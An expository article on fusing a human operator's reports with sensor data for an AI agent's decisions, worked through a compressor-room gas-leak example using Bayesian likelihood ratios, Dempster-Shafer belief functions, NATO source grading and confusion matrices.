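# Weighing a human teammate's reports against sensors: what data-fusion theory implies for an AI agent

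## Event streams, data fusion and the report of a person on the spot

Complex event processing (CEP) software matches patterns in streams of simple events to detect larger situations as they happen. Banks use it to spot fraud in card transactions, warehouses to track shipments, and tunnel and plant operators to catch failures early. Data fusion is the wider field that studies how to combine data from several sources into one estimate of what is happening.

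An AI agent that receives an event stream and has to choose an action may have a person as one of its sources, such as an operator in the room who reports what they observe. Often the agent cannot check that report before it must decide. Fusion theory has several answers to how much weight the report should get when the sensors contradict it, and they rest on quite different assumptions about the source.

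### One rule and where it can go wrong

*Introducing Uncertainty in Complex Event Processing*, by Cugola, Margara and colleagues, uses the example of a road tunnel with sensors that measure temperature and oxygen. Each reading is a primitive event, a notification with a type, a time and a few values, such as 24.5 °C at kilometre 16.2. A ventilation breakdown is a composite event, which the software has to infer because no sensor measures it directly. One rule produces a "malfunction" event when oxygen is at 18% or lower and a sensor within 10 km measured more than 30 °C in the preceding five minutes. The software selects the readings that meet each condition, combines them by place and time, and sends out a new event with the location and both measurements. Other rules average several readings, or fire only if something, such as a nearby traffic jam, did not happen.

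In this plain form the rule either fires or it doesn't. *Probabilistic Complex Event Recognition*, a survey by Alevizos, Skarlatidis and colleagues (2017), found that until recently most systems made no effort to handle uncertainty. Some of the uncertainty it describes comes from the inputs. An event can go missing because a sensor fails or an obstacle blocks its view. Noise can corrupt a value, either at random or systematically, as when the light reaching a camera changes through the day. Two detectors can contradict each other about whether the ball is in the picture. The rest of the uncertainty comes from the patterns used to recognise events. For example, a rule for basketball footage that recognises an attack whenever one side has the ball and all its other players are in the opponents' half would also fire on a free throw.

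Cugola and colleagues' model, CEP2U (Complex Event Processing under Uncertainty), handles uncertainty in both the inputs and the rules. It treats each measured value as the true value plus an error with a known distribution. If a sensor shows 31.8 °C and its error is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the true temperature exceeds 30 °C with probability 0.964. The engine translates each rule into a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a table of probabilities at every node. At first the malfunction is the only cause in the diagram, so hot air and low oxygen together prove it. An expert then adds the causes that the rule left out. In the tunnel example, heavy traffic without any malfunction produces a hot reading 15% of the time and a low-oxygen reading 16% of the time. Adding traffic to the network lowers the probability of a malfunction, given both readings, from 1 to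 0.987. CEP2U multiplies the probability for the inputs by the probability for the rule, which here gives about 0.95.

Cugola and colleagues simplify by assuming that every primitive event in the stream really occurred and that none went missing, so false alarms and misses have to go into the rule's network. This is a sensible way to handle an operator's report. The agent can treat it as certain that the operator said "no leak", but to judge whether there is a leak, it needs a separate table of how often operators say "no leak" when there is one.

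The other, riskier simplification in CEP2U is to treat a composite event as certain when it feeds a higher rule. Cugola and colleagues tested this on simulated streams where they knew the truth and found that it biased the results towards false positives, though accuracy stayed above 0.8. An agent does the same thing when it writes "the operator confirmed there is no leak" in its notes and then reasons from that as certain. Any error the operator made, in either direction, carries through to the agent's conclusions.

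In those tests CEP2U did best with a threshold of 0.5, where it behaved just like the engine without probabilities, so the probabilities did not in themselves make detection more accurate. They do let users pick another threshold when a miss is worse than a false alarm. Cugola and colleagues give the example of a nuclear power plant, where even a low-probability warning deserves attention.

### Data fusion and the assumption of reliable sources

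Steinberg, Bowman and colleagues (2023), who helped to shape the field's standard model, now define data fusion as "the process of combining data to estimate entity states". An entity can be nearly anything, from a radio pulse to a battle. A US military panel, the Joint Directors of Laboratories, wrote the first definition in the late 1980s. It was narrower, covering positions, identities and threats. The current version of the panel's model sorts fusion problems into five levels: signals, individual objects, situations, likely outcomes, and the condition of the fusion system itself. Inferring a gas leak from several readings is a situation problem, while checking whether a detector has drifted out of adjustment concerns the condition of the system. An operator is harder to place because they are both a source of data and part of the scene, and Steinberg and colleagues admit that the boundary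 of "the system" can be uncertain.

Rogova and Nimier surveyed the literature in *Reliability in information fusion* (2004) and found that most fusion operators, the formulas that merge two reports into one, assume every source is reliable. They warned that when sources differ in reliability, a formula that ignores the difference gives worse results. *Revisiting the JDL Data Fusion Model II* (2004), by Llinas, Bowman and colleagues including Rogova, adds that most of the common formulas are symmetrical. Swapping the two sources doesn't change the answer, so a failing gauge counts for as much as a sound one. Much later work tries to correct this fault, but averaging reports without considering who sent them still produces it.

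Llinas and colleagues call reliability a second-order uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about how far to trust any probability a source attaches to its own report. They distinguish three kinds of knowledge about reliability: a number for each source, knowledge that some sources are reliable but not which, and only a ranking of the sources. They list three remedies, which are to discard poor data, to adjust a report before fusion to reflect its source's reliability (as Dempster-Shafer discounting does), and to change the fusion formula itself. An agent may have none of the three kinds of knowledge about an operator it has never worked with. Discarding the report is then the easy remedy, but if the operator is the only observer in the room, the agent loses its only eyewitness account.

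### Reliability and credibility

Reliability is a property of a source, and credibility is a property of a single report. A gauge that everyone distrusts can be right about a leak that an operator with a good twenty-year record gets wrong. Military intelligence staffs therefore grade the two separately, using a scheme that is part of NATO doctrine. A letter grades the source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and a number grades the report from 1 (deserves full belief) to 5 (improbable). F and 6 are outside these scales and mean that the evaluator has no basis for judging the source or the report, respectively.

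In NATO's rating system, a probably true report from a usually reliable source gets B2. The evaluator must rate the source (the letter) and the report (the number) independently, so that a source's good reputation does not make an implausible report seem more credible. When the source is a sensor, the evaluator can use the system's known accuracy, but the rest of the rating is partly subjective.

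Dragos's *STANAG 2511* reproduces the fuller wording of a 2003 NATO standard. The letter E means that people have used the source and found it unworthy of any confidence, and F means that nobody has used it before. A single score between 0 and 1 tends to lose this distinction between a bad source and an unknown one. The numbers rate how a report fits with other information. Grade 1 requires confirmation from a separate source, and grade 5 means that the item positively contradicts earlier information.

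The gas leak example shows the scheme's limits. A new operator who says "no leak" while the alarm is sounding gets F5. If the operator had spoken first, the alarm would have contradicted the earlier information, and the detector would have received the low grade. The order of arrival should not matter that much. Deciding whether to stop the plant or keep it running also requires numbers, and the scheme has no rule for turning F5 into that decision.

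### A gas leak in numbers

Suppose a compressor room has a gas leak 10% of the time in situations like this one. This is the prior, the probability of a leak before any report comes in. The posterior is the probability after a report. The room's gas detector alarms in 90% of leaks and in 10% of cases without a leak, and it is alarming now. The operator in the room reports "no leak". Operators report this in 20% of leaks, because they miss some, and in 90% of cases without a leak.

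It is easiest to count cases first. Out of 1,000 such occasions:

| | Leak | No leak |
|---|---|---|
| All occasions | 100 | 900 |
| Detector alarms | 90 | 90 |
| Detector alarms and operator says "no leak" | 18 | 81 |

Half of the 180 alarms occur during a leak, so an alarm raises the probability of a leak from 0.10 to 0.50. The operator says "no leak" after 99 of those alarms, and 18 of the 99 are leaks, so that report lowers the probability to 0.18.

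The same sum is quicker in odds, the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it isn't. A probability of 0.10 is odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio of a report is how many times more probable the report is if there is a leak than if there is none. Bayes' rule then takes one line:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.10 = 9, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds. The operator's "no leak" has a ratio of 0.20 / 0.90, or 2/9, which turns even odds into 2 to 9, a probability of 2/11 or 0.18. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of a leak, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged, however confident the speaker sounded. The order of the alarm and the operator's report makes no difference here because the odds are simply multiplied by both ratios.

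Suppose that stopping the plant means a loss of 1, whether or not there is a leak, and that an unattended leak means a loss of 4. If the probability of a leak is *p*, the expected loss from keeping the plant running is 4*p*, so the agent should stop the plant when *p* is above 0.25 and keep it running when *p* is below that. On the alarm alone it should stop, since the expected loss from running would be 2. With the operator's report, *p* is about 0.18 and the agent should keep the plant running, at an expected loss of about 0.73.

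The operator's report thus reverses the decision, but only by a thin margin, and the result depends on a miss rate that may not have been measured. After the alarm the odds of a leak are even, and the threshold probability of 0.25 is odds of 1 to 3, so the report needs a likelihood ratio below 1/3 to keep the plant running. If operators missed 30% of leaks instead of 20%, the ratio would be 0.30 / 0.90, or exactly 1/3, and at any higher miss rate the agent should stop the plant.

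The calculation also leans on conditional independence, the assumption that, once the true state is fixed, one source's errors say nothing about another's. In symbols:

P(alarm and "no leak" | leak) = P(alarm | leak) × P("no leak" | leak)

The same has to hold when there is no leak. This condition is weaker than saying that the two reports are unrelated, since both respond to the gas. It fails if something other than the gas affects both. For example, steam might set off the detector and also hide a real leak from the operator. It also fails if the operator looks at the detector's display before answering, because their report then partly repeats the detector's reading.

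The most obvious error is to count a repeated report as new evidence. If the operator says "no leak" twice and the agent multiplies the odds of a leak by 2/9 each time, the probability of a leak drops to 0.05. If the operator was only repeating themselves, it should have stayed at 0.18. Muesing (2019), in *Fully Bayesian Human-Machine Data Fusion for Robust Dynamic Target Surveillance and Characterization*, treats this as a central difficulty in fusing human reports with automated tracking. Successive reports from one person are generally not conditionally independent, and people often draw on information the system has already counted.

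### What sets a person apart from an instrument

Treating the operator as a second, less reliable detector, as we have so far, undersells them in some ways. A person on the spot can notice things that no sensor in the room measures, such as a contractor welding under the detector, a fresh tag on a valve, or a hiss behind the pump. In *Towards hard+soft data fusion*, Gross, Nagi and colleagues complain that the field historically concentrated on physical sensors ("hard" data) and neglected what people observe ("soft" data), although people's observations have much to offer.

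Some event-processing research does include people. In *The Event Crowd*, Yadav, ul Hassan and colleagues built an engine that sends doubtful events to online workers for checking. Their motivating case is a public wildfire map. The map includes satellite data that marks a square kilometre as hot without establishing that anything is burning, and a video labelled as a wildfire turned out to be about a games console. Workers can also report events without being asked, and the engine treats these like events from any other source. The engine puts the same question to several workers and merges their answers, so one careless reply need not do much harm. The agent in the compressor room lacks this protection because it has only one operator to ask.

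A detector comes with a calibration sheet that records how it responds to known amounts of gas, but the operator has no equivalent. Muesing notes that human error rates are hard to establish beforehand, partly because the number of possible confusions grows with the number of possible answers. The rates may also vary with conditions. The 20% in the example could be an average that includes 5% for an operator who has walked round the compressor with a hand-held meter and 50% for one who glanced in from the door. After the alarm, a report of "no leak" from the first operator would lower the probability of a leak to 0.05. The same report from the second would leave a probability of 0.36, and the agent should stop the plant.

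In *Towards context aware data fusion* (2015), Jenkins and colleagues tried to put such conditions into the model. They point out that earlier work had mostly made up the error rates of human observers and ignored the circumstances. They varied the rates with factors that experiments had shown to affect accuracy, then ran simulated reports through a fusion system. The system's F-measure, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missed matches, rose by 0.16 for working out which reports concerned the same thing and by 0.20 for assessing the situation. These gains are large, but the data were synthetic. The method also needs some information about the conditions under which the person was looking, and an agent that receives only the words "no leak" has none.

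Unlike an instrument, the operator may also have a stake in the answer. They may have to explain a stoppage to the shift manager, or stand next to the compressor if it keeps running. Either could bias the report, and a person who knows how the agent will respond can choose what to report for its effect. The 20% and the 90% are then no longer fixed properties of the source, because they depend on how the agent uses the report.

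## Dempster-Shafer theory: treating doubt about a source as ignorance

The gas-leak calculation used a prior and two error rates for the operator. An agent that has just met the operator may have none of these figures, but Dempster-Shafer theory lets it use the report anyway. The agent estimates how likely the operator is to know what is happening, assigns that share of its belief to the report, and leaves the rest uncommitted.

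The statistician Arthur Dempster laid the foundations of Dempster-Shafer theory in 1967, and Glenn Shafer developed them into a general theory of evidence in a 1976 book. The core idea is older than the Bayesian way of weighing evidence. In *Probability judgement*, Shafer (2016) traces it to George Hooper in 1699 and Jakob Bernoulli in 1713, who worked on how far to believe testimony.

### Betty and Sally

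Shafer's standard example is a witness called Betty, who is reliable with probability 0.9. She says that a limb has fallen on Shafer's car. If she is reliable, her report is true, and if she is unreliable, it may still be true by accident. Her report therefore justifies a belief of 0.9 that a limb fell and a belief of 0 that no limb fell. The zero means that her report gives no reason to think that no limb fell, not that Shafer is certain one did.

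A second witness, Sally, who is also reliable with probability 0.9, independently says the same thing. Their story lacks support only if both are unreliable, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so belief that a limb fell rises to 0.99.

If Sally instead says that no limb fell, she and Betty can't both be reliable, which rules out a case that had a probability of 0.81. The remaining cases are that only Betty is reliable (0.09), only Sally is (0.09), or neither is (0.01). These add up to 0.19, so Shafer divides each by 0.19 to make the total 1 again. He ends with a belief of 9/19 that a limb fell, 9/19 that none did, and 1/19 left uncommitted.

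Shafer argues in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* (1992) that sometimes nobody can construct a convincing probability for the event itself, in this case that a limb fell. No witness like Betty had ever told him about something falling on the car, so he had no record of how often such reports are true. He did have a record of how often witnesses like her were reliable on other subjects, and that figure carries over to this one.

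An agent in the compressor room could easily be in the same position. Leaks are rare, so the agent may have no record of what operators say during one. It may still have plenty of experience with how often operators' reports about valves and pumps turn out to be correct.

### Mass, belief and plausibility

A mass function *m* divides one unit of belief among sets of possibilities. The set of all the possibilities is written Θ (theta), and mass on Θ is belief that the evidence doesn't commit to anything. Betty's report puts 0.9 on "limb fell" and 0.1 on Θ. Two further quantities follow from the masses:

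Bel(A) = the sum of *m*(B) over every non-empty set B that lies inside A

Pl(A) = the sum of *m*(B) over every set B that overlaps A = 1 − Bel(not A)

Belief, Bel, is the total weight of the evidence that implies A, and plausibility, Pl, is the total weight of the evidence compatible with A. After Betty's report alone, "limb fell" has a belief of 0.9 and a plausibility of 1, while "no limb fell" has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.1.

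The sets matter more when there are several possibilities. Pichon (2025), in *Introduction to the theory of belief functions*, imagines a country that expects an attack on one of two cities or three military bases. An ally sends word that the target is the first base or the first city, over a link that is broken with probability 0.1. This assigns 0.9 to that pair and 0.1 to the set of all five targets. Belief in the first base alone is 0, since nothing singles it out from the city, but its plausibility is 1. A probability distribution would have to split the 0.9 between the two, and nothing in the message justifies any particular split.

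Treating a source as unreliable is also different from disbelieving its report. Shafer used the theory to work out which part of an old house was built first, and one item of evidence was a neighbour's opinion about the original building. Shafer gave that opinion a support of 0.08 and left the other 0.92 uncommitted, rather than counting it as evidence that the neighbour was wrong.

### Discounting and Dempster's rule

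A source may attach its own doubts to a report, so that the report arrives as a mass function instead of a flat statement. Shafer's discounting then adjusts it for the source's reliability *r*:

*m*′(A) = *r* × *m*(A) for every set A other than Θ

*m*′(Θ) = *r* × *m*(Θ) + (1 − *r*)

The agent adopts the report as its own opinion when *r* = 1, but when *r* = 0 all the mass moves to Θ and the agent's beliefs stay as they were before the report.

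Dempster's rule combines two mass functions. It multiplies each mass in one by each mass in the other and gives the product to whatever the two sets have in common. Products that land on an impossible combination make up the conflict, κ (kappa), and the rule removes them and scales up the rest:

κ = the sum of *m*₁(B) × *m*₂(C) over all B and C with nothing in common

*m*(A) = [the sum of *m*₁(B) × *m*₂(C) over all B and C whose overlap is exactly A] / (1 − κ)

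In the gas leak, let the detector have a reliability of 8/9 and the operator 7/9. The detector is alarming and the operator says "no leak". There are four cases:

| | Operator reliable (7/9) | Operator unreliable (2/9) |
|---|---|---|
| Detector reliable (8/9) | Impossible: 56/81 | Leak: 16/81 |
| Detector unreliable (1/9) | No leak: 7/81 | Could be either: 2/81 |

The possible cases add up to 25/81. Dividing by that total gives a belief of 16/25, or 0.64, that there is a leak and 0.28 that there is none, with 0.08 left uncommitted. The plausibility of a leak is 0.64 + 0.08 = 0.72.

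The 0.08 makes the agent look well informed, but the conflict κ was 56/81, or 0.69. Before the division, more than two-thirds of the mass was on an impossible combination, which the final result doesn't show. Pichon treats high conflict as a sign that the model's assumptions may be wrong, so an agent should record κ next to the result. When conflict is nearly total, the rule can give very odd answers, as the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed with an example. The rule also requires the sources' reliabilities to be independent, which fails if, say, the same dog makes two witnesses think they heard a burglar.

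### The same answer from likelihood ratios

The reliabilities 8/9 and 7/9 look arbitrary, but they carry the same information as the error rates in the earlier Bayesian calculation. To see this, take a source of reliability *r* that reports a leak, and add a prior probability *p* of a leak. Written as a mass function, the prior puts *p* on "leak", 1 − *p* on "no leak" and nothing on Θ. Before the final division, Dempster's rule gives:

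leak: *p* × *r* + *p* × (1 − *r*) = *p*

no leak: (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*)

The division scales both by the same factor, so the odds of a leak don't depend on it:

odds of a leak = *p* / (1 − *p*) × 1 / (1 − *r*)

This is Bayes' rule with a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − *r*). The detector's reliability of 8/9 gives a ratio of 9 for a leak. The operator's reliability of 7/9 gives a ratio of 9/2 for "no leak", or 2/9 for a leak. Both match the earlier figures. Multiplying the two ratios for a leak gives 2, which with the 10% prior again gives a leak probability of 0.18.

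Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, proved this for any number of states. If the agent starts from an ordinary prior, it can replace each mass function with the plausibilities of the single states, use these as likelihoods, and get the same posterior by multiplication.

The formula also works backwards, and then it shows what a reliability figure has to mean:

*r* = 1 − P(report | report is false) / P(report | report is true)

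For the operator's "no leak" this is 1 − 0.20/0.90 = 7/9. Reliability therefore differs from accuracy. Someone who answers by tossing a coin is right half the time and has a reliability of 0. A source that is right 70% of the time in either state has a reliability of 0.57. An agent that entered 0.70 as the reliability would apply a likelihood ratio of 3.3 instead of the correct 2.3. This mistake is easy to make because "70% reliable" sounds like "right 70% of the time".

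Pearl suggested that belief functions might serve best as a way to translate what people say into likelihood ratios. A person who says "I think there's a leak, but I'm only 20% sure" usually expects the listener to become more worried. An agent that starts at a 50% probability of a leak would lower its estimate sharply if it treated the 20% as a probability. If it treats the 20% as support for a leak, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.8 = 1.25, and the probability rises to 0.56.

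### What the agent gains, and what it pays

If the result is the same once there is a prior, any advantage of the theory must lie in the steps before the prior is introduced. One advantage is that it distinguishes having no reports from having contradictory ones. Before anyone has reported, all the mass is on Θ. After Betty and Sally contradict each other, nearly half the mass is on each side. A single probability could be 0.5 in both cases, although in the second the agent has heard from two good witnesses, at least one of whom is unreliable on this occasion.

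Dempster-Shafer theory is also well suited to vague reports. An operator may say that something is leaking but it could be gas or compressed air. The agent can assign a mass of 7/9 to the pair "gas or air" without having to guess how to divide it between the two. The agent could also express this with likelihoods by giving gas and air the same value, but the mass function is closer to what the operator said.

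The agent can also discount a prior that it only partly trusts. Suppose the 10% leak rate comes from a different plant and the agent gives it a reliability of one half. Discounting then assigns 0.05 to a leak and 0.45 to no leak, and leaves 0.50 uncommitted. Combining these values with the alarm and the operator's report gives a belief of 0.51 in a leak and 0.43 in no leak, with 0.06 uncommitted.

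The theory doesn't require the agent to supply a prior, which is the feature its supporters value most. In the gas leak example, however, leaving out the prior leads to an unwarranted shutdown. On the two reports alone, belief in a leak is 0.64 and plausibility is 0.72, both far above the 0.25 at which the agent should stop the plant. With the same reports and the 10% prior, which accounts for leaks being uncommon, the probability is only 0.18, so the plant should keep running.

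The range from 0.64 to 0.72 doesn't contain 0.18, so belief and plausibility can't be lower and upper bounds on the probability. Shafer agrees, and says the name "belief function" was meant to prevent that reading.

Some users turn the result into probabilities just before deciding. *Deep evidential fusion with uncertainty quantification and reliability learning* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) does this by dividing each state's plausibility by the total. Here that gives 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.36), or 0.67, which is the same figure Bayes' rule gives with a prior of 50%. The agent avoided choosing a prior, but this step has the same effect as choosing one that is five times too high. Shafer opposes this step too, because he thinks one shouldn't pretend to have evidence just to make a decision look tidier.

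### Pearl's critique and the replies

Pearl's main objection is that belief functions don't measure what people usually want to know. On Pearl's reading, Bel(A) is the probability that the evidence proves A. In the gas leak example, 0.64 is the probability that only the detector is reliable, in which case its alarm proves there is a leak. But an engineer looking for a faulty part wants to know how likely a part is to be faulty, and the probability that the evidence proves it faulty is a poor guide to what to replace.

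Belief functions can make useless information look valuable. Suppose Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich. Peter will guess which by tossing a coin, and Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right. Paul's chance of winning is 50% whichever sandwich it is. But his belief in winning, as a belief function measures it, is 0, because neither side of the coin guarantees a win while the sandwich is unknown. Once Mary says what she made, the belief rises to 0.5, whichever sandwich she names. If Paul acted on these beliefs, he would pay Mary to tell him, even though the answer can't improve his chance of winning. This is a serious defect for an agent that has to decide whether a question to the operator is worth the delay.

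Pearl also found that belief functions can't represent some common kinds of knowledge. For example, a calibration sheet gives the chance of an alarm with and without gas but no prior for gas, and no belief function matches that information. The usual workaround treats each rule as a separate piece of evidence. From "if A then B, with certainty 0.9" and "if not A then B, with certainty 0.7", it produces a belief in B of 0.63, although B should get at least 0.7 whether or not A is true.

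Shafer replied that Pearl takes probabilities for granted. There may be no class of similar cases from which to work out the chance that a tree fell on the car, and a made-up figure can outweigh the little evidence there is. Shafer finds the principle behind the sandwich persuasive only when it is settled in advance that one will learn either B or not-B. *The validity of Dempster-Shafer belief functions*, another reply in the debate, accepts Pearl's argument under its stated assumptions but questions whether a degree of belief must mean the same thing regardless of how one arrived at it. Philippe Smets, who developed a version of the theory without underlying probabilities, blamed most of the errors in the theory's literature on people who apply Dempster's rules uncritically.

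The dispute over when those rules apply matters most for an operator's report, and it centred on a puzzle about three prisoners. One of Art, Bob and Carl will be executed, and each has a one-in-three chance of being chosen. Art persuades a guard to name another prisoner who will go free, and the guard names Carl. Dempster's rule raises Art's belief in his own execution to one half. It would have done the same if the guard had named Bob, so Art's prospects get worse whichever name the guard gives. If the guard picks at random when Bob and Carl will both go free, the correct probability that Art will be executed is still one third.

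Shafer's explanation is that the guard never names Art, which biases what Art can learn. Dempster's rule requires that sources don't choose their messages in a systematically misleading way. Pearl, in *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"*, answered with an example involving a thousand guards. If each names Carl without knowing about the others, Bob is very probably the victim, because otherwise some would have named him. Dempster's rule still gives one half. Pearl concluded that any theory of evidence has to account for how a report came about, and that a reasonable guess about this is better than none.

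On a question with two answers, such as leak or no leak, Pearl's approach seems the better one for an agent that has to act. The likelihood ratios keep everything in the reports that affects the posterior, and the agent needs a less precise prior than Shafer feared. The two reports have a combined likelihood ratio of 2, and the threshold for stopping the plant is odds of 1 to 3, so the agent should stop it if the prior odds are above 1 to 6, a probability of about 14%. The agent therefore only has to judge whether leaks occur in more or fewer than one in seven situations like this one, without knowing how common they are in this room. If it can't judge even that, Shafer's warning about invented figures applies in full.

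### Reliability that depends on the true state

Plain discounting gives each source one reliability, but a source can be better at recognising some states than others. Contextual discounting allows for this with a separate reliability β (beta) for each possible true state. Huang and colleagues give the effect on plausibility:

new Pl(state) = 1 − β + β × old Pl(state)

Their example is a cardiologist who examines a patient with either a heart disease or a lung disease. The cardiologist's opinion is 0.7 for heart, 0.2 for lung and 0.1 uncommitted. The cardiologist is fully reliable if the patient has a heart disease, but has a reliability of 0.6 if it is a lung disease. Accounting for this reliability lowers belief in heart disease from 0.7 to 0.42, because the cardiologist might also diagnose a lung patient with heart disease. The plausibility of lung disease rises from 0.3 to 0.58, while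 that of heart disease stays at 0.8.

If the operator flatly reports "no leak", the plausibility of a leak is 0 before discounting. The formula raises it to 1 − β, where β is the operator's reliability when there is a leak. The operator's reliability when there is no leak doesn't affect this result, because a "no leak" report can only be wrong if there is a leak.

The operator in the example needs two values of β. The value for a leak is the 7/9 already used. If the operator always reports either "leak" or "no leak", they say "leak" in 80% of leaks and in 10% of other cases. A "leak" report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 8, so β for no leak is 7/8. With a single reliability, the agent would misjudge one of the two reports.

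The gap is wider for the operator who glances in from the door and misses half of all leaks, because β for a leak is only 4/9. That operator's report of "leak" would still deserve serious attention, because a cloud of vapour seen from the door is still good evidence of a leak.

Huang and colleagues use the method to outline tumours in medical scans. Their neural network learns how reliable each kind of scan is for each kind of tissue from images in which the correct answer is known. An agent would need similar data about its operators, such as past reports that someone checked afterwards.

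### A source that says the opposite

Discounting can weaken a report of "no leak", but no reliability *r* between 0 and 1 can turn it into evidence for a leak. At *r* = 0 the likelihood ratio is 1, and the report leaves the odds unchanged. Discounting therefore cannot make proper use of reports from someone the agent knows always says the opposite of the truth, even though those reports are as useful as a perfectly honest witness's.

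*Relevance and truthfulness in information correction and fusion*, by Pichon, Dubois and Denoeux, divides reliability into relevance, which means that a source has useful information about the question, and truthfulness, which means that it passes on what it knows. Pichon (2019), in *Information correction and fusion using belief functions*, illustrates the difference with watches. A broken watch is irrelevant because its hands have no connection with the time. A watch still set to summer time in winter is relevant but untruthful, and anyone who knows this can work out the right time from it.

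If the source is irrelevant, its report moves to Θ. If it is relevant and truthful, the report stands. If it is relevant and untruthful, in the crudest sense of saying the opposite of what it knows, the agent negates the report by moving each mass to the complementary set:

*m*′ = P(relevant and truthful) × *m* + P(relevant and untruthful) × (*m* negated) + P(irrelevant) × (all mass on Θ)

Plain discounting is the special case of a source that is certainly truthful.

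The table applies this to the operator's "no leak". The last column starts from the even odds after the alarm.

| What the agent assumes about the operator | No leak | Leak | Uncommitted | Likelihood ratio for a leak | Probability of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant with probability 7/9, always truthful | 7/9 | 0 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 0.18 |
| Relevant with probability 7/9, untruthful in one of seven such cases | 6/9 | 1/9 | 2/9 | 3/8 | 0.27 |
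| Irrelevant | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Relevant with probability 7/9, always untruthful | 0 | 7/9 | 2/9 | 9/2 | 0.82 |

If an operator who knows the answer has a one-in-seven chance of giving the wrong one, the probability rises above 0.25 and the agent should stop the plant. With plain discounting, the agent could at best ignore the report from the operator in the last row and leave the probability at 0.50.

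A source can be untruthful without being dishonest. Pichon, Mercier and colleagues (2015), in *Proposition and learning of some belief function contextual correction mechanisms*, describe a witness, Jane, who says that a murderer had a beard. Since she last saw the four suspects, the bearded ones have shaved and the others have grown beards. She is sincere, but anyone who applies her words to the suspects' present faces will pick the wrong two. The same could happen in the compressor room if a technician had swapped the meaning of two indicator lamps and nobody had told the operator. The operator's honest "no leak, the light's green" would then be evidence of gas.

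The agent needs good grounds for negation, because reversing a truthful operator's reports turns good evidence into bad. An operator who discovers that the agent reverses their reports can also start telling the truth, and the formula does not account for that change.

A more ordinary fault is to rule out a leak without having looked properly. Pichon and colleagues can represent this because they let a source be untruthful about only some of the possibilities, and in only one direction. Suppose an operator tends to rule out leaks without grounds, but never reports one without grounds. When they say "no leak", the agent should put the leak back among the possibilities, which leaves it with Θ. When they say "leak", the agent should accept the report. If the agent gives a probability of 2/9 to the operator having this habit, then "no leak" keeps 7/9 of its mass and the remaining 2/9 moves to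 Θ. This is contextual discounting again, with a β of 7/9 for a leak.

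## Bayesian weighting: modelling how a person errs

The three prisoners puzzle showed that an agent can draw the wrong conclusion from a true statement if it ignores how the statement came about. In Bayesian weighting, the agent therefore first models what the operator would report in each possible state of the room, then uses that model to weight each actual report.

### Why the same words can carry different weight

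*Updating Probabilities*, by Grünwald and Halpern, uses "protocol" to mean the rule by which a source decides what to report. An agent that ignores the protocol treats "the operator said X" as if it meant only "X is true", and rules out the states inconsistent with X. The paper calls this naive conditioning. The agent can instead list every combination of true state and report, give each a probability, and keep only those that contain the report it received.

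Suppose a compressor is leaking at the valve, the flange or the seal, with equal probability. The agent asks the operator to name one part that is sound. The operator makes no mistakes but can't see the valve from where they are standing, so they can only name the flange or the seal. They say "the flange". If the seal is leaking, they had to name the flange. If the valve is leaking, they could have named either visible part. If they pick at random between the two, the answer "the flange" is twice as probable with a leaking seal as with a leaking valve. The probabilities are therefore 2/3 for the seal and 1/3 for the valve, whereas just crossing out the flange would have given 1/2 each.

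This is the three prisoners problem set in a compressor room, and the answer depends on the operator's habits. If they name the flange whenever they truthfully can, the probability that the valve is leaking is 1/2. If they prefer to name the seal, the probability is 0, because they would have said "the seal" if the valve were leaking. The operator is perfectly accurate in all three cases, so no reliability figure could distinguish them. I think this is the best argument for the Bayesian view.

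Crossing out the states that a report rules out gives the right answer only if the report was equally probable in every remaining state, a condition statisticians call "coarsening at random". Grünwald and Halpern show that this condition holds rather rarely, and in puzzles like this one it can't hold for every possible report at once.

The same reasoning applies to silence. If an operator calls 80% of the time when there is a leak and 10% of the time when there isn't, hearing nothing has a likelihood ratio of 0.20 / 0.90, the same as an explicit "no leak" in the earlier example. If the radio is dead, silence is equally likely with or without a leak, so the ratio is 1.

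### Confusion matrices and systematic bias

A confusion matrix is a table of how often a source gives each report in each true state. Here is one for an imaginary operator who tends to take gas leaks for harmless leaks of compressed air:

| Operator's report | Gas leak | Air leak | No leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Gas" | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| "Air" | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| "Nothing" | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

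The agent takes the row for the report it received, multiplies each entry by the probability that the state had before the report, and divides by the total so that the results add up to 1. Suppose the instruments alone give 0.50 for gas, 0.10 for air and 0.40 for no leak, and the operator says "air". The products are 0.150, 0.080 and 0.032, and the final probabilities are 0.57, 0.31 and 0.12. The probability of gas rises because this operator often says "air" when there is gas but seldom when there is no leak, so the report mostly counts against "no leak". Plain discounting with a single reliability would have lowered the probability of gas.

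A confusion matrix can also show when a source's accuracy is misleading. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015) mentions volunteers on a galaxy-sorting project who label every object an elliptical galaxy. If 70% of the galaxies are elliptical, such a volunteer is right 70% of the time. But the volunteer gives the same label whatever the galaxy's true type, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the label provides no evidence about the type.

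If an agent knows that a source is wrong 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, that source is as informative as one that is right 90% of the time, because the agent can reverse its answers. If the agent can't tell which of the two it has and both are equally likely, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, so the report gives no evidence either way. With more than two possible answers, a reliably wrong source is less informative than a reliably right one, because it rules out one answer without identifying which of the others is true.

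*Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) tests the method on images. A person gave a single label, such as "dog", and an image classifier gave a probability for every label. In one example, the person said "dog" and the classifier gave 0.78 to the correct label, "bear". The combination still favoured "bear", at 0.74. On one set of images, the person was wrong 4.62% of the time, the classifier 6.10% and the combination 2.85%. On a harder set of distorted images, the error rates were 9.99%, 11.1% and 6.62%. Adding the classifier helped on both sets, even though it was less accurate than the person, because the two made different mistakes.

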